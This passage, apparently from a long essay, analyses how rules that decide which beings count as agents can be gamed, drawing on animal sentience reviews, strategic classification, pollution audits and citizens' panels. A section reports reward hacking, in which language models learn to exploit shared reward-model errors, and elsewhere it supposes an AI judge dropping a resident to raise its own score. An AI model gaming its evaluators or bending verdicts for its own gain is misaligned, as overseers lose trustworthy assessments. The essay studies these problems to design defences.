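Inspecting a system's architecture helps only against gaming by the system itself. A language model can't rebuild its own architecture to meet the indicators, but its maker can. Butlin and colleagues judged in 2023 that no current AI system was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators. A company could add a component that broadcasts information to all the others if it wanted its assistant to qualify, or leave it out if it didn't. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) describes a milder case in which Replika, a companion chatbot, comes close to showing awareness of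 its own thinking, partly because its designers prompt it to write reflective diary entries.

Mikeda, whose own scheme combines thresholds with gradations, admits that nobody has fully solved the gaming problem. She partly answers it by requiring agreement between different kinds of evidence, including evidence about a system's architecture, because a system that imitates one trait won't automatically show a coherent pattern across all of them. She cites Andrews's later view that a cluster of signs from independent sources is good evidence even when a single sign could be faked. Her answer is reasonable, but it depends on the sources being independent. Mikeda acknowledges that the simpler of her two ways of combining evidence treats her five dimensions as independent when they may not be.

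### How often would a real agent be excluded?

The gaming problem is that some systems seem to qualify as agents but don't. It also gives people an easy excuse to reject systems that do qualify, since an owner can dismiss anything his AI system does as an imitation of human text.

Suppose a city counts a being as an agent if it shows at least five of the eight signs of agency, and an inspector has a 0.2 probability of explaining away each sign that is really present. He might say, for example, that an octopus opens a lid by reflex. The 0.2 is invented to illustrate how the rule behaves.

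A being with all eight signs is excluded only if the inspector explains away four or more. If his errors are independent, the chance of this is:

1 − (0.168 + 0.336 + 0.294 + 0.147) = 0.056

The numbers in brackets are the chances that he explains away none, one, two or three signs. So the being has about a 6% chance of exclusion. A being with exactly five signs counts only if he explains away none of them. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so this being has a 67% chance of exclusion.

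Now suppose that the inspector makes a single decision about all the signs. With a probability of 0.2 he decides that everything the being does is imitation, and otherwise he accepts every sign. Each sign is still explained away 20% of the time, but the results are very different:

| Signs really present | Excluded if errors are independent | Excluded if all signs fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6% | 20% |
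| 7 | 15% | 20% |
| 6 | 34% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |

Shared errors more than triple the clearest agent's risk of being rejected. They lower the risk for a being with exactly five signs, because it then has one chance of being rejected instead of five. A list therefore protects beings well only if they have signs to spare and the inspector's errors are mostly independent. For a being with only the minimum, the list is a sharp cutoff, and an inspector can exclude it by denying any one of its five signs.

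Errors shared by only some of the signs can still wrongly exclude a being. If two of the eight signs are always found or missed together and the rest are independent, a being with all eight has an 8% chance of exclusion. With three linked signs the chance is 14%, and with four it is 20%, because missing those four is enough to exclude it. An owner who wants to exclude an octopus could therefore look for a single doubt that applies to four signs, such as a claim that somebody trained the animal before the inspector filmed it.

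Some criteria on existing lists are linked in this way. In 1991 a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics listed opioid receptors and the effect of painkillers as separate criteria. Birch and colleagues merged them because painkillers normally act through the same mechanisms as the body's own chemicals. But their list still has separate criteria for whether painkillers change an animal's behaviour and whether an injured animal values them. Nicola Clayton, a Cambridge psychologist who wrote the foreword, asks whether these two tend to occur together. If a drug only made crabs sluggish, both results might be misleading in the same way.

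The city could make exclusion less likely by requiring only three signs. If errors are independent, a being with all eight would then have about a 0.1% chance of being excluded. If the errors are shared, the chance stays at 20%, because an inspector who dismisses one sign dismisses them all. The lower requirement could also let in more impostors. Suppose a simple program has none of the signs but can fake each one with a probability of 0.2. If the fakes are independent, the program has about a 1% chance of passing when the rule requires five signs and a 20% chance when it requires three. If one trick fakes all eight, the chance is 20% under either rule.

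All these figures assume that the inspector makes errors at random. An inspector who wants to exclude a being attacks the weakest evidence first and stops once he has explained away enough. True crabs met exactly five criteria in the 2021 review. Persuading a new panel to lower its confidence in one of them from high to medium would reduce the evidence from strong to substantial, without anyone having to show that crabs fail any criterion.

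### What happens when programs train against several judges

Research on language models tests in practice whether several judges are harder to fool than one. Companies often train these models with a reward model, a second program that learns from human ratings to score answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well, including ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes. One obvious remedy is to use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models.

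In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models. One version used the lowest of the five, so an answer scored well only if every model rated it highly. When they had a language model write many answers and picked the one with the best combined score, the ensemble almost eliminated overoptimization, in which scores rise while the answers get worse. When they trained the language model on the scores, the ensemble reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevented the rest. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement to test the results, so their experiments couldn't reveal mistakes that this model shared with the ensemble.

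*Helping or Herding?* (Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found such shared mistakes. Its ensembles also did better than single reward models, and the benefit was greater when the members had separate initial training than when they differed only in the last stage. But the ensembles did not eliminate gaming. For instance, a language model trained to be helpful began to format its answers as lists because all the reward models overrated lists, and neither averaging the scores nor taking the lowest can correct a mistake that all the models share.

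More recent work suggests that independent judges are hard to find. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A city that asked five leading AI systems to assess an octopus might therefore get far fewer than five independent opinions.

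The analogy with a list of signs is imperfect, because a language model in training gets feedback on thousands of answers and can gradually learn what the judges overlook, whereas an octopus cannot practise. The analogy is much closer for an AI system whose developer trains it against the published list. It also suggests that adding more signs of the same kind will help less than adding one that could go wrong only for a different reason. For the octopus, the city could combine films of its behaviour with recordings from its nerves, and have a different laboratory collect each.

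### Choosing the signs and paying for the evidence

An interested party can also influence the list before anyone applies it. Suppose the octopus shows the first five signs of agency but lacks the other three, which concern other minds, self-knowledge and changing one's goals. The aquarium owner could propose counting those three double because they are the most sophisticated. The maximum score would rise from 8 to 11, and if the pass mark stayed at five-eighths of the maximum, it would rise from 5 to almost 7. The octopus would still have 5 points but would no longer count as an agent, even though nobody had disputed which signs it shows.

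Birch and colleagues refused to give their criteria numerical weights because these would be partly arbitrary. They consider valuing painkillers especially convincing evidence and having nociceptors weak evidence by itself, and they ask assessors to keep such differences in mind when using the count. This avoids disputes over weights but leaves more to judgement, which an assessor can also bend. Counting every sign once can be gamed too, because splitting "plans several steps ahead" into "makes plans" and "carries out plans" doubles the weight of planning.

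The choice of signs matters even more. Most chatbots lack a body, so an AI company could propose having one as a sign of agency, and Ward discusses whether persons need one. The aquarium owner would prefer signs that involve language. Each could defend their proposal sincerely, since philosophers disagree about whether agency requires a body or language.

Somebody also has to choose which beings to assess. The British environment department picked the animals for the 2021 review because people were already debating whether the law should cover them. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but a creature nobody argues about may never be assessed. Andrews and Birch point out that nobody has systematically looked for sentience in starfish or sea cucumbers.

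Once a being has been chosen for assessment, the result depends on how much research exists. In the 2021 review, Birch and colleagues were never confident that a group of animals failed a criterion, and every unmet criterion reflected a lack of evidence. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* concludes that the amount of scientific attention a group receives limits how strong the evidence for its sentience can be. Scientists have studied octopuses and true crabs for years but have barely studied commercially farmed shrimps, which met only one criterion with high confidence.

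An industry could therefore keep an animal's score low without falsifying results by not funding studies, much as players in the money game avoided learning how their choices affected others. It could also fund studies of the signs it expects the animal to lack. This would be even easier with AI systems, because the company often controls access to the system as well as the funding.

Birch and colleagues' method limits how much anyone can gain by leaving an animal unstudied. They distinguish a sign that researchers have looked for and not found from one that nobody has properly tested, and only the first can support the conclusion that an animal is unlikely to be sentient. They also extend findings from well-studied species to their relatives, so farmed shrimps gained protection partly through research on crabs. This is justified for animals because related species inherit similar bodies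 and brains. It is harder to justify for AI systems, since two programs from the same company may work very differently and two from rival companies may be almost the same.

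## How do the three kinds of rule compare under the same manipulations?

Suppose an AI has given a thousand beings agency scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Someone who wants fewer of them to count as agents lowers every score by 0.05, though no score can fall below 0.

With a cutoff at 0.5, the change lowers the number of beings who count from 500 to 450, and the 50 with scores between 0.5 and 0.55 lose everything. Under a graded rule, with weights proportional to the scores, 950 beings lose 0.05 each and the 50 at the bottom lose 0.025 each on average. The total weight falls by 47.5 + 1.25, or about 49 units out of 500. The group loses almost the same amount under both rules, but under the cutoff the whole loss falls on 50 beings, whereas under the graded rule nobody loses more than a twentieth of a full share.

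The cutoff looks much worse if the manipulator can choose whose scores to lower. He can leave 950 beings alone and take an average of 0.025 from each of the 50 just above the line. This removes 50 units of weight with 1.25 points of false score, or 40 units per point. Under the graded rule, a point never removes more than one unit.

These results depend on where the scores lie. If the thousand scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.6, lowering each by 0.05 removes 500 beings under the cutoff rule. If they are spread from 0.8 to 0.9, it removes nobody. The graded rule loses 50 units in both cases. When every score falls by 0.05, the cutoff rule does better if fewer than about 5% of the beings are within 0.05 above the cutoff. That share has to be measured from scores that nobody has manipulated, because gaming can empty the range just above the cutoff, as it did when French companies declared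 49 employees.

A list of signs has no single score to lower, so the comparison is rougher. Suppose the thousand beings are divided equally among the nine possible results, from no signs to all eight. If a being needs five signs to count, about 444 qualify. If an interested party discredits one sign, such as planning, about 69 of these drop out, assuming that the eight signs are equally common. If he discredits two, about 159 drop out. The second sign excludes about 90 more beings, compared with 69 for the first, because some beings that had six signs are left with only five after the first is discredited.

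### Five manipulations, three rules

The table applies the five ways of gaming a classification to each kind of rule.

| | Sharp cutoff | Graded weight | Multi-indicator criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the criterion | Moving one number can exclude a whole group, but anyone can see it move. | A new scale can change every weight without changing the ranking, so it looks like a technicality. | Adding, splitting or reweighting signs can exclude beings and pass for scientific progress. |
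| Applying it with bias | Two doubtful calls can decide everything near the line and nothing far from it. | Every doubtful call pays a little, and no single one stands out. | A being with spare signs survives a few bad calls, unless one doubt covers several signs. |
| Altering the being | A slight change is enough if the being is near the line. | Any change pays, but a large gain takes a large change. | The owner may have to suppress several abilities, which could ruin a product. |
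| Shaping the evidence | The worst of several test results can tip a borderline case. | The worst of several results lowers any being's weight. | If nobody studies a sign, the being gets no credit for it, and nobody has to lie. |
| Redrawing boundaries | Splitting can put every part below the line, while copies just above it each get a full share. | Many faint copies add up, unless they have to share one weight. | Splitting can leave each part with too few signs, while copies of a qualifying system all qualify. |

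A cutoff offers the largest gain for the least effort, but only for beings near it, while graded weights offer a small gain everywhere. A list makes cheating harder than either, as long as the owner has to suppress or explain away each sign separately. How hard it is also depends on the being, since a program is easier to alter than a mouse.

The rules differ most in how visible the manipulation is and whom it harms. When a cutoff excludes an octopus, the octopus loses all its standing as an agent, and anyone who wants to defend it has a clear decision to challenge. When a graded rule takes 0.05 from each of a thousand beings, each loss is too small to be worth contesting. Under a list, the losers are mostly beings that show only just enough signs to qualify and those that scientists have barely studied. If the manipulator wants to get something included, everyone who already counts gets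 a smaller share.

None of the three rules is best in every case. A low cutoff protects ordinary adults best, because they are far above it and nobody can rank those who pass. An octopus is better off with a list if the evidence comes from independent sources. Graded weights limit the damage from any one false result, so they are useful where mistakes are common but nobody has a strong motive to cheat.

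### What it costs to game a rule

Computer scientists have studied how the difficulty of gaming a rule should affect which rule to choose. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues give the example of a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

The model has two players. The Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Contestant has true features x but can present features y instead at a cost of c(x, y), and he picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so he cheats only if c(x, y) is less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict on y to match the correct verdict on x.

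A Jury that expects cheating can move the line for acceptance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which people have scores from 1 to 100 and qualify at 50. Acceptance is worth 1, and each extra point costs a third. With the line at 50, people who score 48 or 49 raise their scores and are accepted. With the line at 52, a person who scores 49 doesn't raise her score, because the three points she needs would cost as much as acceptance is worth, and every verdict is correct. But people who score 50 or 51, who already qualify, now have to raise their scores to be accepted.

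The laboratory that wants its mice to fail is a Contestant who prefers rejection, so the city would have to lower its line to counter it. To counter a company that wants its program to pass, the city would have to raise the line, and it can't do both. Raising the line would also exclude an octopus with a score of 51, which doesn't know the rule and can't improve its score.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and only a rough estimate of the spammers' costs. Costs are easier to estimate for spammers, who lose money when they remove a link, than for a laboratory that can choose among five ways of cheating.

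The Jury can also deter cheating by checking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, describe a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or lie about her assets at a cost of 0.2. If the lender catches her lying, she loses another 2. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the lie costs her 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so she lies. With a 40% chance, it costs 1.0 on average, so she earns the credential. A trait that is easy to fake can still be useful evidence if somebody checks it often enough.

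Lists are harder to check efficiently. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when applicants can cheat through overlapping sets of features and inspections are limited, finding the best way to divide the inspections is NP-hard. This means nobody knows an efficient method for all large cases. A company that can fake several of the eight signs of agency in different combinations would create this kind of problem.

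### Lotteries and noisy tests

Moving the line fails if cheating is so easy that no line is high enough. Braverman and Garg show that a lottery can still help. Suppose half of a group qualifies and scores 2, and the other half doesn't and scores 1. The burden of faking a 2 is half the benefit of acceptance. If the Jury accepts only people with a 2, everyone with a 1 fakes a 2 and gets in. Accepting everyone or nobody is no better, so every fixed rule is right about only half of the group.

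Suppose the Jury always accepts a 2 and accepts a 1 with a probability of one half. Faking a 2 raises the chance of acceptance by a half and costs half of what acceptance is worth, so nobody has a reason to fake. The Jury is right about everyone who qualifies and half of those who don't, or 75% of the group. The incentive to fake depends only on the difference between the two chances, so the same lottery would stop a laboratory from making its mice look like 1s if that cost half of what exclusion was worth.

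Braverman and Garg also look for the rule with the highest accuracy after subtracting what qualified people spend on gaming. They prove that, under some simple assumptions about costs, a rule can always achieve the best result without giving anyone a reason to change their score. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance rises between any two scores by no more than the cost of moving between them.

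This closely resembles a graded weight, except that it gives a chance of counting instead of a fraction of a share. It suggests that graded weights would stop gaming when each manipulation costs more than it saves. If each wrong turn in the cheese test saves the laboratory 10 cents' worth of cage but costs 15 cents to produce, the laboratory loses money by gaming the test. For software, a change may cost almost nothing, so the weights would have to be almost flat, and they would then hardly distinguish an agent from a thermostat.

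In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) extend the argument to any number of features. The best lottery can never do worse than the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a lottery with one possible result. They prove that the best lottery does strictly better if even the best fixed rule makes mistakes and there are two equally good rules that people can't game at the same time. For example, one test of agency might reward a program for trying again after a failure, and another for abandoning a hopeless task early. A company that tuned a crude program for one test would spoil its result on the other. This works only if the company doesn't know which test it will face. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) separates this case from the one where people learn the result of the draw before they respond.

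A lottery over who counts could give identical applicants different verdicts, which the law may forbid, as Braverman and Garg acknowledge. They prefer to add noise to the evidence and keep the rule fixed. In their example, people who score 1 look like a 2 half the time. They could cheat to look like a 2 every time, but the gain wouldn't exceed the effort, so they don't, and a plain cutoff at 2 again classifies 75% of the group correctly. In another example, noise also removes an unfairness between two groups, one of which can cheat more easily than the other. Without noise, the single cutoff that is best overall suits the larger group and makes more mistakes about the smaller one. An AI that judged a million programs and a hundred octopuses by one cutoff might likewise make more mistakes about the octopuses.

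Noise can make manipulation easier if the interested party runs the test. A mouse that finds the cheese 95% of the time will almost never score below 0.5 bits in a run of 100 trips. If the city made the test noisier by shortening it to ten trips, the laboratory could run it five times and submit the lowest score, which would have a 36% chance of being below 0.5 bits.

### Keeping the weights uncertain

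Inspectors could instead publish the signs of agency but hide how much each one counts. Similarly, Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who don't know what the examiners will ask have to study everything. In contrast, the magazine *U.S. News* published the weights in its ranking of law schools, and some schools invented jobs for their graduates to improve their employment figures.

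Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse an employer who wants balanced work on two tasks. Only the worker knows which task he finds easier. If simple pay rates are known in advance, the employer can't get both types of worker to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. She can instead commit to a coin toss that decides which task pays more, and the worker doesn't know the result when he divides his effort. A worker who dislikes risk will then work on both tasks to insure himself.

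The coin toss exposes the worker to more risk, so the employer has to pay him more. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better if the worker has no private knowledge, if he doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer has too little need for balance between the tasks. Uncertainty is better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when he strongly dislikes risk and measurement errors are small. It is also better when spreading his pay over both tasks would hardly reduce his risk, because the errors are small or closely correlated.

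These conditions fit a rule about agents poorly. A company with thousands of AI systems can treat the result for each one as a small gamble, so uncertainty may not worry it much. The employer benefits from work on both tasks, but a company that fakes all eight signs evenly is no more honest than one that fakes three. Hidden weights would mainly make cheating more expensive.

Hiding the rule can also increase mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes several times as many mistakes as she would by publishing the rule. The factor depends on how long people remember old rules and how many different starting points people can disguise as the same thing. Hardt and colleagues add that secrets leak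 and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

### When the Jury is the one cheating

Hardt and colleagues' model and those that build on it assume that the Jury wants correct verdicts. But an AI that raises its own score by no longer counting a paralysed resident as an agent benefits from a wrong verdict. It also avoids the Contestant's penalty for changing features, because it can change the rule or misreport the result instead.

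Each remedy can then be used to cheat. A Jury that may raise the line to keep out fakes can use that as an excuse to raise it against real agents. A Jury with secret weights can choose them after it has seen the octopus. A biased inspector can blame a low score on noise.

Lotteries are especially easy to abuse. Braverman and Garg prove that even an honest Jury has a reason to break its promise to use the lottery. Once the lottery has persuaded everyone to show their true scores, the Jury can improve its accuracy by ignoring the lottery and rejecting all the 1s. A dishonest Jury has a further motive, and outsiders may not notice the cheating. If ten beings each have a 50% chance of counting, three or fewer will get in about 17% of the time by luck alone. With a thousand beings, a count of 450 would look suspicious, but the Jury could admit exactly 500 and still choose which ones.

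Studies of auditing deal with this kind of decision-maker. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) mentions that if a company is allowed to publish its own data as proof that its system is fair, it can fool auditors with a biased sample.

The ranking of the rules therefore depends on who is likely to cheat. A fixed, published cutoff is the easiest rule for a clever Contestant to exploit, since he knows exactly what threshold he has to reach, but it is also the hardest for a dishonest Jury to bend in secret. Hiding or randomising the rule makes it harder for the Contestant to exploit and easier for the Jury to bend. When the Jury is an AI or an owner that gains by excluding others, the published rule is the better choice, even though it will let in some fakes.

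### Combining thresholds and gradations

Some writers combine the rules, hoping to get the advantages of each. Mikeda uses thresholds to decide when a new kind of duty begins, and gradations to decide how much a system's welfare weighs within each level. Her scheme is about possible consciousness, and agency is one of its five dimensions. At the second threshold for agency, for example, people should respect a system's pursuit of its goals where this is compatible with safety.

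The gradations soften the thresholds but don't remove them. In the version that simply counts evidence, a system reaches Stage 2 if it passes the first threshold on three dimensions or the second threshold on one. Mikeda finds that OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, passes the first threshold on "2–3 dimensions" and places it at Stage 1. But under her rule three dimensions would put it at Stage 2, so a developer who wanted to avoid the heavier duties would only have to dispute one dimension.

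The other version requires enough evidence of consciousness for a system to pass Stage 1, no matter how strong its agency is. This prevents a company from getting its program in by showing off its planning, but it gives up the main strength of a list. If an inspector has a 20% chance of explaining away the evidence of consciousness, every system has at least a 20% chance of being kept out, however many other signs it has. The rule would also protect only agents that seem to feel something, though it was supposed to protect all agents.

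Mikeda warns about "incremental drift", in which small updates carry a system across several thresholds but no single update triggers a review. An owner could plan this. She also treats each running copy as a separate subject, so her scheme has the problem of mass copying. She gives less weight to signs that a system's makers designed it to show. That is sensible when a company wants its chatbot to seem conscious, but a company that wanted its chatbot to seem unconscious could script some of the signs and then dismiss them all as scripted.

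### A few broad levels

Kagan would use about half a dozen levels of status at most, because people can't reliably place animals on a finer scale. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, calls the result a step function, in which status stays the same within a level and jumps at the next one. Each jump is a cutoff, though a smaller one.

Suppose the thousand beings in the example are sorted into six equally wide levels with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Lowering every score by 0.05 pushes 50 beings across each of the five lines, so 250 beings lose 0.2 each and the total loss is again 50 units. A manipulator who targets only those 250 removes 8 units of weight per point of false score, compared with 40 under the single cutoff and 1 under the graded rule. Each lie removes less weight than it would under the single cutoff, but five times as many beings are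 close enough to a line for a lie to move them across it.

Kagan reduces this problem by normally assigning status by species, or by an even broader group. The laboratory would then gain nothing from a mouse's two wrong turns, because no one would test that mouse to find out how much it counts. He also thinks that people who had to judge each animal's abilities would routinely give animals far too low a status. The weakness is that a single decision about a species affects all its members, as it has for rats and mice in American laboratories. AI systems have no species, so somebody would have to decide which programs belong together.

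The rule also allows exceptions. A dog that wrote poetry would move up, and a human with an extreme cognitive impairment might move down. Kagan is unsure how far down, partly because moral rules have to suit what people can bring themselves to do, and people may be unable to treat impaired humans as no better than animals with similar abilities, which would protect those humans. Although Kagan doesn't draw this conclusion, the same reasoning could keep pigs at a low level because farmers refuse to treat them better, which would reward the people with the most to gain.

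He argues for using only a few levels because human judgement is limited, and he accepts that better judges could use more. An AI that could keep track of a thousand levels would have much less reason to stop at six. As it added levels, it would bring back the small inequalities between ordinary people that come with a continuous scale.

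## Which procedures keep an interested party from deciding who counts?

However many levels a rule has, somebody has to assign each being to one, and the rule is safer if that person gains nothing from the answer. Under an old legal principle, no one should judge their own case. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. The principle applies without proof of bias, which is useful in disputes about agency because an honest change of mind can look exactly like a self-serving one.

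The aquarium owner clearly shouldn't assess his own octopus, and an AI shouldn't decide whether to count a paralysed resident if dropping her would raise its score. But anyone else the city appoints will be human. Humans already count, and every new member of the list gains a claim to space, money or computing time that humans now use. If any stake disqualified a judge, nobody could judge. Asking an AI wouldn't help, since it might itself be a candidate for the list.

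American courts face the same difficulty when somebody sues over judges' pay. In 1980 the Supreme Court heard such a case because disqualifying every judge would have left the parties with no court. This exception, the rule of necessity, lets interested judges decide but doesn't make them impartial. The city can still look for judges with small stakes. Suppose a better home for the octopus costs €50,000 a year. If the owner has to pay, he saves that much by denying that the octopus is an agent. If a city of 500,000 people shares the cost, each citizen on a panel saves ten cents. The citizens may still favour their own species.

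### Choosing the test before the cases

An inspector who publishes a test of agency before she knows which beings will take it can't design it to include or exclude a particular one, such as an octopus. The study of parents who chose a research method before they saw the results gives this some support. But people can often foresee which beings will be tested. An aquarium owner who helps write a general test already knows which animals he keeps, so he can still shape the test around them.

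Fixed criteria also go out of date, and different laws fix them at different times. Meredith and Hawkins (2026), two members of Britain's Animal Sentience Committee, compared how British laws define "animal". A lobster counts as an animal under the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 but not under the 1986 act on scientific procedures, so a researcher needs no licence for a painful experiment on one. They recommend that the other laws refer to the 2022 definition, so that one update would change them all. An industry could then no longer rely on whichever old definition suited it, though lobbyists would have only one definition to try to change.

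Criteria therefore have to change sometimes. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) suggests that anyone who departs from an earlier decision should do so knowingly and point to new evidence or to a reason the earlier decision overlooked. The owner could still propose a stricter test, but he would have to cite something learned about octopuses since the last test, or a reason that test overlooked.

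### Who pays the inspector

The best evidence for separating inspectors from owners comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, but each plant chose and paid its own. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, usually less than the required measurements cost, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

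Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants, together with the state's pollution regulator. They put a random half of the plants under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
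2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, at first 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, readings bunched just below the legal limit, much as French companies' declared headcounts bunched at 49. The table shows what share of particle readings from boiler smoke fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

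| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for these particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants also polluted less, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones.

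Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so their experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. They warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors after more than two years. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Software now assigns them, so neither auditors nor regulators choose who inspects a plant.

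The city could charge every aquarium a fixed fee and choose its inspector by lot. Repeat readings would be harder to copy, because a second college can measure smoke from the same chimney, but a second inspector applying a vague test of agency can only give another opinion. If the first inspector's pay depends on agreeing with that opinion, she does best by sharing the second inspector's prejudices. Paying for accuracy requires something like the cheese test, which leaves both inspectors little to interpret.

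### Making exclusion harder than inclusion

Britain's 2022 act makes it easier to add animals than to remove them. *Supplementary and general*, the part that defines "animal", lets a minister add further invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve. It gives the minister no power to remove any animal, as *The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill*, a 2021 memorandum from the environment department, Defra, states explicitly. The US Department of Agriculture could exclude rats and mice by regulation, but a British minister who wanted to exclude octopuses would need a new act. Needing an act would make the exclusion public but wouldn't rule it out, since Congress eventually wrote the exclusion of laboratory rats and mice into law.

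The British rule does less for a being that isn't yet on the list. According to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, a minister who considers another invertebrate sentient "may" extend the act to it, but doesn't have to.

Birch sets a low bar for attention. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to design precautions. They must then consider which precautions are proportionate. If there is too little evidence, a being can still be an "investigation priority", as spiders are on his list. Where no welfare rules exist yet, he would also require companies that want to farm such animals to get a licence and, if necessary, fund the missing research. This would stop an industry from keeping an animal unprotected simply by never studying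 it.

Decision theory can express a burden of proof as a number. Let p be the probability that a being is an agent, H the harm of wrongly excluding it, and C the cost of wrongly including it. Including it is the better bet when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

p > C / (C + H)

If wrongful exclusion is nine times as bad as wrongful inclusion, a being should count once its probability of being an agent passes 10%. Suppose the octopus starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. To exclude it, the owner has to reduce those odds by a factor of 1.5 if the threshold is 50%, but by a factor of 13.5 if it is 10%. The lower threshold also makes it easier for a man to get his program counted. If the program starts at 2%, he has to raise its odds about fivefold instead of 49-fold.

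Birch doesn't use such a formula, because people disagree about the probabilities. In a commentary on his book, Zuradzki argues that the priority it gives to avoiding under-attribution (overlooking real sentience) needs a justification more specific to each domain. A ratio of nine may be reasonable for octopuses but much too high for programs that anyone can copy.

### Citizens' panels and people who speak for others

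When a decision trades one value against another, experts may build their own priorities into their advice without noticing. Birch calls this the "tyranny of expert values". Under his proposal, experts would judge whether a being is a sentience candidate, and a panel of citizens would then decide what to do about it:

1. Organisers recruit at least 150 people who represent the population.
2. The panel may add members to speak for small groups or for beings that can't speak for themselves.
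3. It splits into groups of 10 to 25 to question experts and deliberate.
4. It applies four tests to each possible precaution. The precaution must be permissible in principle, do enough about the risk, cost no more than is reasonably necessary, and be consistent with the treatment of similar cases.
5. Elected politicians accept, change or reject the result.

The second step matters most to a being that isn't counted. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 was unresponsive for about five months because of inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. Staff presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. After she recovered, she described how frightening and painful her treatment had been. Somebody like her could tell a panel what an unresponsive patient may be going through. An octopus can't do this for other octopuses, and the person who knows it best may be a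 keeper employed by its owner.

The panel could also refuse to add anyone. Birch accepts this risk because he thinks the public would have more confidence in an expansion the panel chose than in one it was ordered to make.

The division of labour also leaves experts to make the first decision, which is who counts as a candidate. *Sentience and society*, another commentary on the book, objects that the framework takes too little account of the values already present in the science. The definition of a candidate illustrates the problem, because data alone can't settle which possibilities are irresponsible to ignore.

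Evidence that such panels work is thinner than the evidence about auditors. Birch took part in British panels on genome editing in 2021 and 2022 and found that members deferred to experts on the science but disagreed with them about values. He has also applied the four tests in retrospect to border and school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither exercise compared a panel's decisions with those of a minister or a committee of experts.

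### A committee that ministers have to answer

Britain already has a permanent body, the Animal Sentience Committee, that examines whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals. Its six members include vets and animal welfare specialists. The committee chooses which policies to examine, and ministers must reply to its reports in a statement to Parliament within three months.

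The Animal Sentience Committee (2025) criticised the government over its ban on XL Bully dogs, concluding that ministers had lacked the data to understand fully how the ban would affect the dogs. Ministers must respond to the committee's reports, but they don't have to agree with them. In the UK government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2025), they rejected a central body to coordinate the enforcement of animal welfare law and a minimum level of resources for enforcement, but agreed to publish more about enforcement. In *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026), they saw merit in a UK-wide ban on selling glue traps but did not commit to one.

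The committee has no say over who counts, because its remit excludes the definition of sentience. When Meredith and Hawkins criticised the definitions of "animal", the committee's chair noted that their opinion wasn't a formal report, so the government didn't have to respond. Meredith and Hawkins also asked for a clear process for reviewing evidence of sentience, so that laws can keep up with it.

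### Review and appeal

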